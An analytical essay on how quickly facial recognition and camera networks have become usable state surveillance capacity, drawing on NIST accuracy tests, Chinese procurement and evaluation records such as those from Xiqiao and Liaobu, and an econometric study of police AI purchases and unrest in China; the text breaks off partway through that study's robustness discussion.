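# How fast AI surveillance has turned into state capacity: the record in China, Britain, the Gulf and importing countries

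## What state capacity means here and how to measure it

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored pictures and finds the closest matches. Police forces widely adopted it in the second half of the 2010s, after a new generation of algorithms had cut error rates, and governments from China and Britain to the Gulf states, Russia and Iran have since bought it along with very large numbers of cameras. Years can pass between a purchase and the first arrest, so a government that owns the equipment may not yet be able to do what the vendor promised. Both supporters, who expect less crime, and critics, who expect fewer protests and in some cases dictatorships that nobody can remove, tend to assume that it can.

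State capacity means a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory and population, whether those decisions are good or bad. A camera network adds to that capacity whether the government uses it to find a murderer or to find everyone who went to a rally.

In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that people conflate when they call a state strong. Despotic power is what rulers may do without bargaining with anyone outside the government, while infrastructural power is what the state can get done throughout the country. Mann illustrates despotic power with a queen who shouts "off with his head", which works only if the victim is at hand. An emperor could have any courtier killed and still not know who lived in a village three weeks' ride away. A modern democracy is roughly the opposite, since its leaders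 can't execute anyone on a whim but can tax almost every wage at source.

Face recognition bears mainly on infrastructural power, and the political scientist James Scott explained why in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials who want to tax, conscript or arrest people must first be able to tell them apart. Scott called a society legible to the extent that officials can read it from their records, and traced how permanent surnames and land registers made societies more legible. A crowd is illegible to police who know nobody in it, but a camera linked to identity photographs could give them a list of names. Somebody still has to read the list and go to the addresses, and much of the supposed capacity can be lost at that stage.

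### Six steps from algorithm to effect

A government has to do several things before a working algorithm can change crime or dissent, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that a state has reached it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working algorithm | An independent benchmark of its error rates | Whether any government runs that version |
| Purchase | A signed contract | Whether the supplier delivered |
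| Installation | A working camera that captures usable faces | Whether any software searches the images |
| Connection to databases | A working link to a watchlist or identity database | Whether staff look at the results |
| Routine use | Logged alerts, with what staff did about each | Whether crime or dissent changed |
| Measured effect | A change measured against similar places or periods without the system | How long the change lasts |

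The lag is the time in years between two of these steps. The order is not fixed. In retrospective facial recognition, police search a database after the event for a match to a stored image of an unknown person. This can skip installation, because the image can come from a phone, a shop's camera or social media. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counts 252,798 such searches by police in England and Wales in 2024. Police can search more than 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and it needs everything in the table.

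### How a face search works

The software first detects a face in the image and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a string of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. The software compares this template with stored ones and gives each comparison a similarity score. In live use, the stored templates come from a watchlist of people police are looking for, and the system raises an alert when a score reaches a set threshold. Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out in the talk *Face Recognition* (2026) that the system's owner chooses this threshold to carry out a policy.

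Scores are easy to misread. One developer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that no such score is a probability. The threshold of 0.6 in some British live systems therefore does not mean a 60% chance of a match. Police have made this kind of mistake. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites a media investigation in which American officers described an unverified result as a "100% match".

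An error rate quoted without its threshold is a poor guide to how face recognition performs on the street. A detective with one photograph can set the threshold at zero and look through the fifty closest faces. A camera on a busy street produces far too many faces for that, so a live system needs a high threshold, which makes it miss many more of the people it is looking for. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) measured this effect in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, using mugshots of 12 million people. Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, but it missed the right person in 15.8% when the threshold was high enough to limit false matches to one search in a thousand.

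Police forces usually answer worries about false matches by saying that an officer checks each alert. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested how well people catch such errors. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them different people whom commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but fewer of those that remained at stricter thresholds, which makes sense because those faces look most alike. The volunteers compared good photographs at their own pace, while an officer beside a van has different information and less time, so the size of the effect may differ in police use.

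### What share of alerts is correct

Two rates measure a live system's accuracy. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the system correctly flags. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it flags. NIST usually publishes the miss rate, which is one minus the TPIR.

Neither rate gives the number an officer most wants, namely how likely it is that the person who set off the alert is the person on the list. That depends also on P, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist:

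Share of alerts that are correct = P × TPIR / (P × TPIR + (1 − P) × FPIR)

The numerator counts correct alerts and the denominator counts all alerts. In an invented case, 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist, so P is 0.0001. With a TPIR of 90%, the system flags 9 of the 10. Even with an FPIR of only 0.1%, it also flags about 100 people who are not on the watchlist. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or 8%, are correct.

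The operator can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the FPIR a hundredfold, to 0.001%, and lowers the TPIR to 70%. The system now flags 7 wanted people and about 1 person who isn't, so nearly nine in ten alerts are correct, but it misses 3 wanted people. The operator could instead keep the original threshold and move the camera to a place where 1 passer-by in 100 is on the list. The system then flags 900 wanted people and 99 others, so 90% of alerts are correct even though the algorithm hasn't improved. A government looking for a large part of its population therefore gets more reliable alerts than one looking for a few fugitives, though a longer watchlist also gives each innocent face more chances to resemble somebody on it.

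The FPIR also varies with the demographics of the people scanned. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, and NIST gives an example in which East Asian women set off false matches about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. Part of that gap comes from the test database, which held more than three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, so the ratio would differ with another database.

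### When the software became good enough

NIST's public tests of face identification are the best available record of when the capability arrived. NIST has run them for more than two decades, on images that developers never see. In the most useful comparison, it ran exactly the same search of a database of 1.6 million people with the best algorithms of October 2013 (results published in April 2014) and those of June 2018. It also tested video of people on the move in 2015 and 2024.

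| Test | Best miss rate, earlier | Best miss rate, later |
|---|---|---|
| Police photographs, right person not ranked first | 4.1% (2013) | 0.23% (2018) |
| Police photographs, FPIR held at 0.1% | 9.7% (2013) | 1.6% (2018) |
| Video, airport boarding gate | 9% (2015) | 0% after rounding (2024) |
| Video, concourse | 35% (2015) | 5% (2024) |
| Video, public space | 26% (2015) | 1% (2024) |
| Video, news footage of celebrities | 62% (2015) | 20% (2024) |

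The photograph results come from Grother and colleagues, who attribute the fall to developers replacing their old methods with deep convolutional neural networks, the type of software used for most image recognition since the early 2010s. Between 2010 and 2013, the leading developer reduced its misses by less than 30%. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013.

Dating when face recognition became good enough for government use requires a standard of accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues say that government users typically need a miss rate below 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. On NIST's photographs, the best algorithm of 2013 failed that standard and the best of 2018 passed it easily. The midpoint is about 2016, so lags counted from then could be off by roughly two years either way. The date is later for very large databases. On NIST's newer and harder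 set of 12 million people, the best algorithm of 2018 still had a miss rate of 10.7% at the same false positive rate.

That gap has since closed, though the later figures are harder to compare. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the 12-million-person test. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gave the Japanese company NEC a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%. Some of the improvement since 2018 comes from a change to the test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) explains that NIST had removed unsuitable images from the test set, which lowered everyone's miss rate.

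Face recognition's progress on good photographs has slowed because so few errors remain. In a vendor's talk at a NIST conference, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025) found that accuracy on mugshots had barely changed over three years in NIST's one-to-one tests, which compare two photographs rather than search a database. Errors on the harder border-crossing images had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in most of NIST's identification tests and had cut its errors on visa and border images by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

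All the photograph results assume a cooperative subject. NIST (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present. The visa photographs come from a dedicated camera, with uniform pose and no glasses. Grother says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality falls within a "capture envelope" of conditions such as pose, lighting and sharpness. This envelope has widened a great deal. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among photographs of 12 million other people, and 2026 algorithms found it from a photograph in full profile. This test of one face shows what is possible, but it doesn't establish how often such searches succeed.

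Street cameras often operate outside the conditions in which face recognition works well, so the video results in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) matter more for live recognition. In 2015 the best software was barely adequate at a boarding gate, where people walk towards the camera one at a time, and it missed a quarter to a third of the people in open spaces. Live recognition in a crowd therefore became workable between 2015 and 2024, but NIST's two tests are not enough to date the change more precisely. The 2024 public-space result allowed ten false positives in ten hours of footage. At that rate, a city running a thousand cameras would get about a thousand false alerts an hour, and would have to raise its matching thresholds and accept more misses. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, the software still worked at 300 metres, but accuracy fell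 sharply at 650.

Cuellar and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by degrading computer-generated faces. Misses rose with blur and low resolution, and false matches became rarer as the images got worse. Grother shows the opposite for false matches in extremely small images, 32 by 24 pixels, where two strangers can score as a strong match. Grother's warning probably deserves more weight for police systems, because the Cuellar experiment used one open-source algorithm and a database of 167 faces.

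The accuracy of the software a police force has installed depends on who developed it and when. In a single test in 2018, error rates ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50% across developers. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. The two from 2014 failed to match them, and the two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. Old software stays in service, so a city that signed a ten-year contract in 2014 without a clause for upgrades may still have the capability of 2014.

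### Cameras, contracts and press releases

The most common proxy for surveillance capacity is the number of cameras, as with the totals in the hundreds of millions that circulate for China. A camera count shows at best how many cameras were installed, and often only how many were bought. It is weak evidence of coverage, the share of places or people that working cameras can observe. Suppose a city announces 10,000 cameras. If 8,000 work, 2,000 of those hang low enough to capture a usable image of a face, and 500 of those feed a recognition system, the city can do live recognition at 500 points, many of which may watch the same few streets. Another city with 1,000 well-placed and connected cameras would have twice the capacity for live recognition, despite having a tenth as many.

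Contract values are also a weak measure of capacity. Vendors sell a "safe city" as a package of cameras, network, command centre and analysis software at a single price, and most of the money may go on cable and buildings. A contract is still the best evidence of when a government bought a system, and it can show which functions the government asked for.

Police figures come closer to routine use but tend to omit how many people on the watchlist the system missed. London's Metropolitan Police reported 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, with 962 arrests and an FPIR of 0.0003%, according to POST. These are good results, and they rule out the flood of false alerts in the invented example above. But a system with a threshold so high that it missed half the watchlisted people who walked past could produce an equally good ratio of correct to false alerts. To find the TPIR,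 testers have to put volunteers on the watchlist, send them past the camera and count how many it identifies. The arrest total also includes an unknown number of people whom officers would have caught anyway.

Vendors, police and governments that want to frighten their opponents all benefit when surveillance appears to work. People who believe a camera can identify them may stay at home whether or not it can. An inflated camera count can therefore reduce dissent, and a fall in protest after cameras are installed is weak evidence that they can identify people.

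## China: the national camera networks

China has more surveillance cameras than any other country. Analysts cited in *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* (Ng, Wong and colleagues, 2025) estimate that it has roughly one for every two people, which would be more than the rest of the world combined. The central government ordered a series of campaigns to build the network, and thousands of local police bureaus, town offices and Party committees bought the cameras.

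### Who ordered the networks and who paid

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, began with identity records, in a project called Golden Shield that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates to 2003. Golden Shield is partly responsible for the country's internet censorship, and it also gave the police databases covering 96% of citizens, with household registration, past travel and criminal history. Local versions let police blacklist people. When someone on the list tried to book a bus, train or plane ticket, the booking identified them without the need for a camera, and police sent officers out.

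The camera campaigns started in the same year. ChinaFile, a magazine published by the Asia Society, traces them in *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*.

| Campaign | Launched | Ordered by | What it was meant to connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | 2003 | Ministry of Public Security | Household, travel and criminal records |
| Safe Cities | 2003 | Ministry of Public Security | City cameras, traffic management and disaster warnings |
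| Skynet | 2005 | Ministry of Public Security | Cameras on main streets and at schools and business centres, later with face recognition |
| Smart Cities | 2012 | Ministry of Public Security | Cameras, other sensors and data on residents' movements |
| Sharp Eyes | 2015 | Nine state and Party bodies | Village cameras with city ones, and the separate networks of different departments |

Sharp Eyes is named after a Maoist slogan about the sharp eyes of the people. Its pilot was in Pingyi, a county in Shandong province that had a million residents and only about 300 police officers. From 2013 the county installed more than 28,500 cameras, and residents received television boxes that let them watch the footage and call the police by pressing a button. One resident used the system to report a collapsed manhole cover, according to state media cited by CSET. The national version began with 48 model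 cities in 2016.

Local officials don't seem to have cared much which campaign they were carrying out. ChinaFile found that buyers sought much the same equipment under Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and that some cited several campaigns at once.

CSET attributes much of the funding to the central government, whereas ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* finds that local governments bore most of the cost. ChinaFile has the better evidence. It cites 3.1 billion renminbi (Rmb) in central subsidies for Sharp Eyes up to the end of 2017, and counts Rmb14.3 billion of Sharp Eyes purchases up to May 2020, a tally it considers incomplete. Both sums are tiny beside the Rmb300 billion (about $44 billion) that analysts estimate China spent on its first generation of surveillance hardware and installation, according to Olcott's (2026) Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance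 network with advanced AI*. Either the purchase notices capture a small part of the spending or the estimate covers much more than Sharp Eyes, and probably both.

Some places avoided paying up front. The police in Meizhou, in Guangdong province, rented their cameras from China Telecom. Their *Project Performance Self-Evaluation Report* (2022) describes a model in which the operator invests, the government rents and the police manage. In Linyi, the city that includes Pingyi, residents contributed Rmb13 million.

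ChinaFile reported that the city of Zhoukou spent Rmb270 million on surveillance in 2018, almost as much as its education budget. That education budget can hardly include the cost of running the schools, since it comes to roughly Rmb25 a head for about 11 million people. In Beijing's Fengtai district, surveillance purchases came to Rmb127 million, against nearly Rmb6 billion for education.

### Full coverage by 2020

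In May 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning agency) and eight other departments set a 2020 deadline for covering all "key public areas" with cameras and directed the authorities to share the footage, according to Xinhua's *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015). Reuters' *China to increase video surveillance in security push* (2015) described the plan as part of a response to violent unrest. The policy also called for connecting all the video systems in those areas to a network.

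In 2021 CSET could not confirm that the government had met the target, though it thought the country had come very close. Confirmation was difficult because local officials decided for themselves what coverage meant. In Nanjing's Luhe district, the video office (2017) planned to film a pedestrian at least once in every 10 minutes of walking in the centre, every 20 minutes outside it and every 30 minutes on the urban fringe. Cameras could meet that standard and still miss most of a person's journey. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* reports that officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong, set a far more demanding standard of 100 cameras per square kilometre, twice the density of government cameras in Chicago. Shishan would have needed more than 33,000 cameras for full coverage, and was trying to buy enough for 30% coverage.

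Villages got far fewer cameras. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Aims For Near-Total Surveillance, Including in People's Homes*, officials in Sichuan province reported installing more than 40,000 Sharp Eyes cameras across more than 14,000 villages, an average of fewer than three per village.

Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Every corner of Beijing covered by surveillance cameras, state media proudly announce* (2015) that the city's police had announced 100% coverage five years early. In 2019 the city was still trying to complete a platform that would let one department see another's footage, so connecting the cameras, the second half of the target, was evidently harder than installing them.

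Purchases under the Sharp Eyes name have continued long after the deadline. In January 2026 the police in Zhengzhou's Shangjie district (2026) were seeking a contractor to build and maintain Sharp Eyes equipment, and required every feed to be online before they would accept the work. Some of these purchases must be replacing old equipment. But the Shanghai Putuo district government's *Interim Measures for Public Security Video Systems* (2024) still listed full coverage and full sharing as goals. Most likely, the important public places in Chinese cities had cameras nearby by 2020, but many of those cameras could not identify anyone.

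### How many cameras there are

Published national totals differ by hundreds of millions, mainly because they cover different sets of cameras. Chen, in *How tensions with the West are putting the future of China's Skynet*, put Skynet at 170 million cameras in 2017 and reported plans for another 400 million by 2020. ChinaFile puts it at 20 million, in 16 provinces and cities. Chen's figure almost certainly includes cameras that the police don't own. CSET's 2021 total, which includes both public and private cameras, was "more than 200 million". That is far below the roughly 570 million there would have been if the extra 400 million had been installed on schedule, which suggests that many of them were not.

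The highest figure, over 700 million cameras, appears in Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State*, which summarises a Radio Free Asia report from April 2026. The same report takes its city figures from an account on X, and these are hard to reconcile with the national total. Seven hundred million cameras would mean one for every two people nationally, the same density the account gives for Beijing and higher than it gives for Guangzhou or Chongqing. The rest of the country, including villages with three cameras each, is unlikely to match the capital.

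Private cameras inflate the totals because Chinese cities require so many of them. Beijing's *Measures for the Management of Public Security Image Information Systems* (2006) required hotels, shops, hospitals, schools, kindergartens, housing estates and car parks to install cameras. Most of these were never part of a police network. In 2019 Beijing sought capacity for about 200,000 cameras on its sharing platform, expandable to a million. The X account gives Beijing 11 million cameras. Even allowing for several years of growth, police could probably watch only a small fraction of the city's cameras from one place. Detectives can still visit a shop and ask for its recording, so the other cameras add to retrospective searches much more than to live recognition.

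### What the purchase records prove: Xiqiao

The best evidence on the build-up is a 2020 study by ChinaFile. It covers about 76,000 procurement notices, dated from 2004 to May 2020, from the website where Chinese agencies invite companies to bid. Among the notices announcing a winning bidder, the phrase "human face" appeared in one from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. Face recognition became accurate enough for government use in about 2016, so large-scale buying followed within two or three years.

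Such records show that officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, made at least six surveillance purchases between 2006 and 2019, aiming to install at least 1,400 cameras. The last purchase, in 2019, was for 300 cameras compatible with face recognition, along with poles, lights and rented fibre-optic cable. McGregor (2020), in *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*, reports that 1,400 cameras had been installed, plus over 300 more with face recognition. According to ChinaFile, 1,400 is the number of cameras officials planned to install, and it includes the 300.

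The buyer, a local office for "stability maintenance", ranked sites by how likely a camera was to get a usable picture, given how people move through them. "Core" points were places such as station security checks, where people queue and show their faces one at a time. "Key" points were busy interiors such as hospitals and shopping malls, and "auxiliary" areas were pavements and scenic spots where crowds wander in all directions. The ranking matches the results of NIST's 2015 video tests. A tourist climbing the town's mountain would pass ten cameras, from the bus station to a giant statue of the goddess Guanyin at the summit.

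The documents prove that one office wanted face recognition in 2019, what it asked for and why, but not whether the supplier delivered 300 working cameras, the software found anyone, or an officer ever responded to an alert. ChinaFile's researchers could not report on the ground in China, and they warn that companies probably exaggerate what their products can do. Xiqiao was ahead of most places. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras the same year, it listed only five as compatible with face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple.

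### What happened after a purchase: Liaobu

An official evaluation from Liaobu, another Guangdong town, covers the steps missing from Xiqiao's records. In 2025 the town's finance office commissioned Guangzhou Maritime University to assess three police camera projects. The police had signed the contracts in 2018 and 2019 for a total of Rmb208 million (about $31 million) and obtained roughly 2,070 camera feeds, including 579 that capture faces.

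All three projects finished late. Final acceptance came about 10 months after the contract for the first, 15 for the main face recognition system and 18 for the last. Work on the second and third began in January 2020, so the pandemic probably explains part of the delay. Even so, a year or more from signature to a working system is a useful estimate for a rich province with experienced suppliers.

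Keeping the cameras running took constant work. By early 2025 the contractors had dealt with 6,888 faults, or more than three per feed. The usual causes were power cuts, failed network switches and broken fibre, along with unpaid broadband bills in one project. The evaluators found that the contractors had repaired all the faults and that at least 90% of the equipment worked normally. They were less satisfied with the supervision, because a supplier had subcontracted the maintenance and the police did not notice at first.

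Money was a bigger problem. Liaobu could not afford to buy its system outright, so it rented, which raised the cost over six years by about 20%. It then paid less and less of what it had budgeted, from 92% in 2020 to 11% in 2024. The evaluators criticise the shortfall without explaining it, but it is consistent with Olcott's report that local governments short of money have delayed or missed payments for surveillance contracts. Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, pulled out of five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024, and one person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems. Cameras from the mid-2010s have also been wearing out, partly because of hot and humid summers.

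### Joining up the data

A working camera may still feed a system that nobody in the next county can search, so even an advanced local tracking system could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 agencies among the buyers in about 22,000 contracts. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches alone kept at least six separate platforms and databases, including one for fugitives and another for migrants.

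The central government has long known about this problem. According to a document from Huawei, which sells such systems, the ministry told police forces across the country in 2012 to integrate and share their video. The 2015 policy still cited inadequate planning and unstandardised networks. Nanjing's *Technical Guidelines for Networking and Sharing Public Security Video* (2018) give some idea of the work involved. They called for a separate file for every camera, a standard caption on every picture, a uniform numbering system and a QR code on the equipment.

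Small cities could centralise their camera feeds. Wuhai, a compact city in Inner Mongolia and one of the first 48 model cities, built one main platform with a branch at the police bureau. Wuhai's police wrote in their *Sharp Eyes Self-Review Report* (2020) that the platform centrally managed the feeds of every government department and outside organisation. The police were assessing their own work, but the design is plausible for a city of that size. There is less evidence for larger systems. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that the organisation had documented purchases for "police clouds", which are meant to pool data by province, but knew much less about whether the pooling had happened.

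Samantha Hoffman, then an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought it wrong to infer from this that the system was merely chaotic. She pointed to common technical standards and to projects planned over decades, which can be effective long before they are complete. That seems right for people the police already watch. A Shanghai man surnamed Zheng, whom the authorities list as a "key monitored individual", told Radio Free Asia that three or four cameras point at his home. They belong to the city police, the district police and the neighbourhood management. The duplication is wasteful, but officials still know when he goes out, so poor data sharing mainly protects people no agency is looking for.

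### Crime and the view from the street

Liaobu's police credit their cameras with results. In one year their video investigators worked on 5,769 reported incidents, identified suspects 1,752 times and caught 818 people. Reports of crimes and other offences in the town fell every year from 2021 to 2024, by 11%, 24%, 23% and 30%, a total drop of 64%.

It is hard to judge how much of that came from the cameras. The evaluators compared Liaobu only with its own past, and the police who recorded the incidents had an interest in the score, since falling crime was worth 10 points out of 100. Some evidence favours the cameras, because in the latest year theft fell by 28% and fighting by 42%, while fraud, much of which happens by phone or online, fell by only 6%. But reports of deliberate damage to property fell by 75%, a drop so steep that a change in how police record it seems at least as likely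 an explanation as the cameras. The figures also don't separate ordinary footage from face recognition, so they can't show what the 579 face cameras added.

The evaluators surveyed 158 officers, all of whom were satisfied overall with the system, but did not survey the public. In 2026, a few residents complained about the cameras to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster critical of the Chinese government. A man from Tengzhou, in Shandong, said they often fail to settle everyday matters such as thefts and damaged cars, or even cases of missing children. Lu Jianrong, from Taixing in Jiangsu, thought they served mainly to issue fines and maintain social stability. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that face recognition had made places such as stations and campuses safer, though that sample was self-selected too.

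The police figures and the complaints are compatible. The older systems could find footage automatically only if police already had a matching image. Otherwise an officer had to watch the recordings, and few forces will spend an afternoon doing that for a scratched car, even if there was a camera outside the victim's door.

### The upgrade after 2024

The older network was also weak against people with no police record, because they were not on a watchlist. Sporadic street attacks in China increased over several years, which experts attribute to a mental health crisis worsened by the weak economy and the pandemic lockdowns. In 2024 Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, responded by directing police to upgrade their equipment and use AI to predict trouble. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the attacks had exposed the limits of the surveillance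 system. He called the old network "reactive" and bad at working out the intentions of people not already under watch.

Olcott examined 12 tenders for the new systems. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted Rmb900,000 for 175 high-definition cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour and raises an alert. The police in Datong asked for a long list of Hikvision equipment, including cameras that classify people by gender, posture and clothing. Such products can also flag crowds, erratic driving or a person lingering by a bridge. The newest let an officer search footage with a written description, which may save a good deal of staff time.

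The budgets were modest, ranging from just under Rmb1 million to about Rmb10 million per district, so all 12 together would come to at most about Rmb120 million. Yaodu's budget works out at roughly Rmb5,100 per camera. Liaobu's face recognition system had cost about Rmb121,000 per camera, although that included servers, storage and six years of maintenance. Because a new AI camera can cost up to three times as much as an older one, some police forces are keeping their older cameras and replacing only the local servers that process the video. Industry insiders said the first installations were concentrated in crowded city districts, including areas around government buildings and military sites.

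Many of the functions are also less new than the sales material suggests. By 2020 ChinaFile had found officials in Zhejiang and Guangxi asking for cameras that would raise an alarm when somebody paced back and forth, and other officials asking for automatic warnings of abnormal crowds. In 2017 police in a district of the northeastern city of Harbin wanted software to predict who might become a terrorist. If those purchases had worked well and spread widely, the minister would have had less reason to order the same thing in 2024. Today's software is much better, so the second attempt may work better. Industry executives said it had already saved police a lot of time in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, but they have products to sell. Nobody Olcott quotes claims that an alert has stopped an attack.

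### The 2025 regulation

The State Council's *Regulation on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems* (2025), which took effect on 1 April 2025, set national rules for cameras in public places. Local governments must build and pay for the cameras on main roads, bridges and squares. Businesses and institutions must do the same in places such as malls, schools, hospitals and stations. The rules ban cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitories, toilets and changing rooms. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it once it has served its purpose.

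Several provisions of the regulation address problems that Liaobu's evaluators had raised. The evaluators suspected that the police and the traffic police were installing separate cameras at the same spots, and the regulation requires local governments to use existing equipment and avoid building twice. A newspaper article published the day the regulation took effect, *Regulating the Installation and Use of Public Cameras* (2025), listed duplicate construction, illegal cameras and leaked footage among the reasons for the new rules.

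The regulation also requires operators to register with the police the location of their systems and the number and type of their cameras. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau gave owners of existing systems until 1 July 2025 to enter them on a national website. The register could give the government a far better count than any published total, but the count would still be incomplete because the duty to register does not extend to private homes or to public places outside the listed categories. The regulation hardly changes police access to the footage. Officers must follow legal procedures and stay within what their duties require, but the regulation does not require them to ask a court first.

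## China: face recognition, health codes and protest

By 2019 Chinese police were buying face recognition in large quantities, partly to control protest. It is hard to tell whether it worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the most serious attempt to find out, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues conclude that police AI does reduce unrest. Their data end in 2020. In 2022, officials used a health app to stop bank customers from protesting, and crowds marched through some of China's most heavily watched cities.

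### What police buy after unrest

Beraja and colleagues counted unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. In an average three-month period, only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as for aid or a change of leader, and threats, such as to boycott. To measure purchases, they went through nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the suppliers against a list of 7,837 face recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

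The study then followed 344 prefectures, which are mostly cities with their surrounding counties. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Going by the study's averages, that is roughly 18 more events followed by 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest and the effect faded after one quarter, so police seem to have been reacting to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

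A contract within three months is quick, but Liaobu's police waited another 10 to 18 months before they accepted their systems as finished.

Police forces that bought AI hired significantly fewer people a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs instead of patrols. This suggests they were using the software, since a force that bought it only to impress its superiors would have little reason to change its hiring. The forces might also have hired less because they had spent their budgets on software, though that wouldn't explain the larger share of desk jobs.

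### Using the weather to test for an effect

The cities with the most unrest buy the most face recognition, so simply comparing cities could make the technology look useless or even counterproductive. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how prefectures responded to weather, which the police can't control. They combined 18 daily weather measures, including rain, thunder and wind speed, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. LASSO, a statistical procedure that picks the most useful predictors from a long list, selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The top selection was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. Weather might matter because it causes hardship, keeps people at home or slows down the police, and the method doesn't need to separate these effects.

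If police AI suppresses unrest, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in places that already have a lot of AI. The economists estimated this equation:

Unrest(i,t) = β₁ × AI(i,t−1) + β₂ × W(i,t) + β₃ × W(i,t) × AI(i,t−1) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i,t)

Here i is a prefecture and t is a quarter. W is the unrest that the weather model predicts, and AI is the stock of police AI contracts signed by the end of the previous quarter. α and γ control for nationwide changes and permanent differences between prefectures, X covers economic output, population and government revenue, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β₂ is the effect of protest-friendly weather in a prefecture with an average stock of AI. β₃ is the change in that effect when the stock is one standard deviation larger, so a negative β₃ means AI dampens unrest.

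| What the economists measured up to the previous quarter | Effect of protest-friendly weather (β₂) | Change in that effect (β₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 to 0.95 | −0.23 to −0.27 |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.91 to 0.94 | −0.57 to −0.66 |
| AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.04 to −0.05 |
| Past unrest | about 0.98 | −0.01 |

One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Such weather led to about 17 extra events in a prefecture with average police AI and about 13 in one with one standard deviation more. Beraja and colleagues say that AI bought alongside cameras halved the effect, though their coefficients imply a cut of 60% to 70%. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which makes sense if officers rarely have time to watch the footage.

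### How far to trust the result

The main estimate is significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis. In the other two it is only marginally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate this large between 5% and 10% of the time. Unrest was also very unevenly spread, so a few heavily reported cities could strongly influence the figures.

The study finds a benefit to police only when conditions favour unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more AI had almost exactly as much unrest as others, and those with more AI and cameras together had more. The estimates imply that the combined purchases reduced unrest only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to it than average. This is probably because police buy where they expect trouble, but it means the study has no reliable figure for how much AI reduced unrest overall.

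Timing is another problem because a stock of contracts can only grow, so most observations with a lot of AI come from the last years of the data, including the first year of the pandemic. If weather came to influence unrest less for an unrelated reason, the analysis would wrongly attribute the change to police AI. The best evidence against this explanation is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with something that should have no effect. Hospitals, schools and state banks were also buying more and more AI, and their purchases barely changed the effect of weather. But the police estimate is imprecise, which weakens the contrast. The gap between the two estimates is 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors by a rough calculation, below the roughly 2 that the usual significance test requires.

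Past unrest didn't change the effect of weather either, so the result is unlikely to reflect a general crackdown after earlier trouble. Local leaders' prospects of promotion also made no difference, and controlling for police hiring left the estimate almost unchanged.

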